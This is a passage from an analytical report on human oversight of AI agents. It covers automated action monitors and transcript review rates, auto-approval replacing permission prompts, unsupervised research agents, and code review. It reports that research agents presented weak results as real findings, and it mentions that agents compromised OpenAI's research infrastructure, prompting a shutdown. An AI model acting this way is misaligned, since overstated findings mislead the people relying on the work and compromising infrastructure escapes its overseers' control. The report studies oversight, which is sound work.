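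Anthropic also reported that people see few of its agents' actions. In August, about 30,000 agents ran at any one time on its main internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 over the month. A separate system reviewed the agents' transcripts afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week, of which about 50 went to people.

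The system flags only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so there must be 50 to 100 million transcripts a week in total. People see roughly one in every one to two million of them through this route, though the engineers who gave the agents their tasks presumably look at some of the others. The reviewers may see only fifty cases because no others deserve attention, or because they don't have time for more. Anthropic could find out by having the reviewers read a random sample of the flagged transcripts that never reached them.

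### What happened when nobody stepped in

Most usage data can't show what people's interventions achieve, because nobody sees how the same task would have gone without them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with almost no human involvement. The questions came from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each paper's central question for up to six days, with $3,000 for using the model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agent had written as they would a conference submission.

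The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. Both reviewers were confident in their verdicts.

The agents failed even though their ideas were reasonable and close to the directions the original authors had taken. They tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Each finished with time left and more than half of its model budget unspent.

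Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to get their drafts reviewed by other AI systems. Over dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviews never accepted a draft, and the AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This is some evidence that an AI reviewer can recognise poor research, although a reviewer that rejects everything would also reject every bad paper. It is stronger evidence that criticism doesn't help if the agent can't tell when to start over.

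Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. A second attempt at one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, ran into nearly all the same problems, so the result doesn't depend on one model or harness. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of the newer models released since. The experiment doesn't show how much human help would have been enough. A single comment on the second day might have saved either project, or an experienced researcher might have had to redirect the agent every few hours.

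Anthropic's agents did much better on a research problem with a clear score. The company asked them how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. (Their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.)

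People had chosen that problem and written the scoring rubric. People also chose the question for the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested, but those agents had to judge for themselves what would count as a good answer. The two projects differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the cause, but it fits the rest of the evidence. An agent can search for a better score for days, but deciding whether the evidence is good enough to publish takes judgement.

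### Four kinds of involvement

A total count of interventions mixes up things that may be moving in different directions:

| What people do | Is it falling? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approve actions | Yes | Automatic approval is more common among experienced users, and software now does much of the checking |
| Answer the agent's questions | Unknown | Snapshots only |
| Set goals | No sign of a fall in choosing what to work on, though people specify less of the method | Company accounts and the AL4 figures |
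| Judge results | People check a smaller share, but not clearly less in total | Code review records |

The fall in approvals is the best-established trend. Part of it comes from a product decision rather than a change in what users want. Since August 2026, an automated check has replaced most approval prompts for many Claude Code subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents the check as a way to start a large task and walk away, which people can't do if they have to approve every command.

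As agents improve, they could ask people more questions or fewer. A better agent finds more of the answers itself, but it also notices more gaps in its instructions, as the newer models in HiL-Bench did, and people give it longer tasks, which have more gaps. Anthropic found that Claude asks more questions on complex tasks, which suggests that the number of questions per task could rise. To find out, a company would have to compare how often successive models ask questions on tasks of the same difficulty, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports this.

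The evidence that people still set the goals is weaker than it looks. OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system, but it has a reason to reassure the public. It also found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote in August, as it had in January. That share would be small even if agents had begun to make important decisions, because a decision like "stop this experiment and try the other one" takes one short sentence, while the code for the other experiment may run to thousands of lines.

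A Stanford study found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of the Claude conversations it examined, according to Webull. The study covers chat more than agents, and it too covers only a single point in time.

At the software company that He and colleagues followed, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes after the push to double output, but they reviewed about 2.4 times as many in total as before. Most of the increase came from approvals without comment.

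### Are people holding capable agents back?

Anthropic thinks models could already work with more independence than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The longest turns in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly, although one would expect jumps with each new model if capability were the only limit. This suggests that people were gradually learning to trust models they already had.

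Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% chance of success. The longest Claude Code turns lasted about 42 minutes, and the median turn about 45 seconds. Anthropic warns that these numbers aren't directly comparable. METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Anthropic measured how long the agent ran. An agent that finished a five-hour task in 42 minutes would fit both numbers, even if nobody had restricted it. Also, few deployers would leave an agent alone with tasks it fails half the time.

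Most of the agents in Pan and colleagues' survey ran for at most ten steps before their user had to step in. But a short run can be all a job needs, since a task like a refund takes only a few steps.

A fairer test would compare the person's decision with what the agent would have done. Anthropic tried this with 129 moments from its researchers' sessions, showing models only the work up to that point and asking for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared the model's step with the person's. It rated Opus 4.5's step better 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, a model from about five months later, better 64% of the time.

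In all 129 moments, the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic chose them to compare models with one another, and says they aren't a like-for-like comparison between models and people. Studying only the researcher's mistakes could make the researcher look replaceable. The same method applied to randomly chosen moments could show how often a person's intervention improved the work and how often it only slowed the agent down.

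### Do the remaining interventions matter most?

If agents take over the easy decisions first, each decision left to people should matter more on average, even as the number falls. The reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering under which speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts come to take most of the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this problem in its own code review.

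Suppose a code change takes eight hours to write and two to review. If an agent writes it in one hour, the whole process takes three hours instead of ten. The process is only 3.3 times as fast, even though writing is eight times as fast, and review takes up two thirds of the time instead of a fifth. Even if writing took no time, the process could be at most five times as fast unless the company changed how it reviews code.

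Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed code change before it is merged. The company estimates that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. People or other checks would still have had to catch the rest.

Anthropic disputes that people's remaining role will necessarily hold AI back. It argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. It also suggests that research judgement may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire. The rise from 51% to 64% is weak support for this because of how Anthropic chose the moments. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues found are evidence against it for now, but they don't show what later models will do.

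In November 2026 METR published an outside review of Anthropic based on internal data and staff interviews. It found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that METR had also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Anthropic redacted much of the report, so outsiders can't check how METR reached that conclusion.

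The most consequential interventions may also be too rare to affect any of these rates. For example, on 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.
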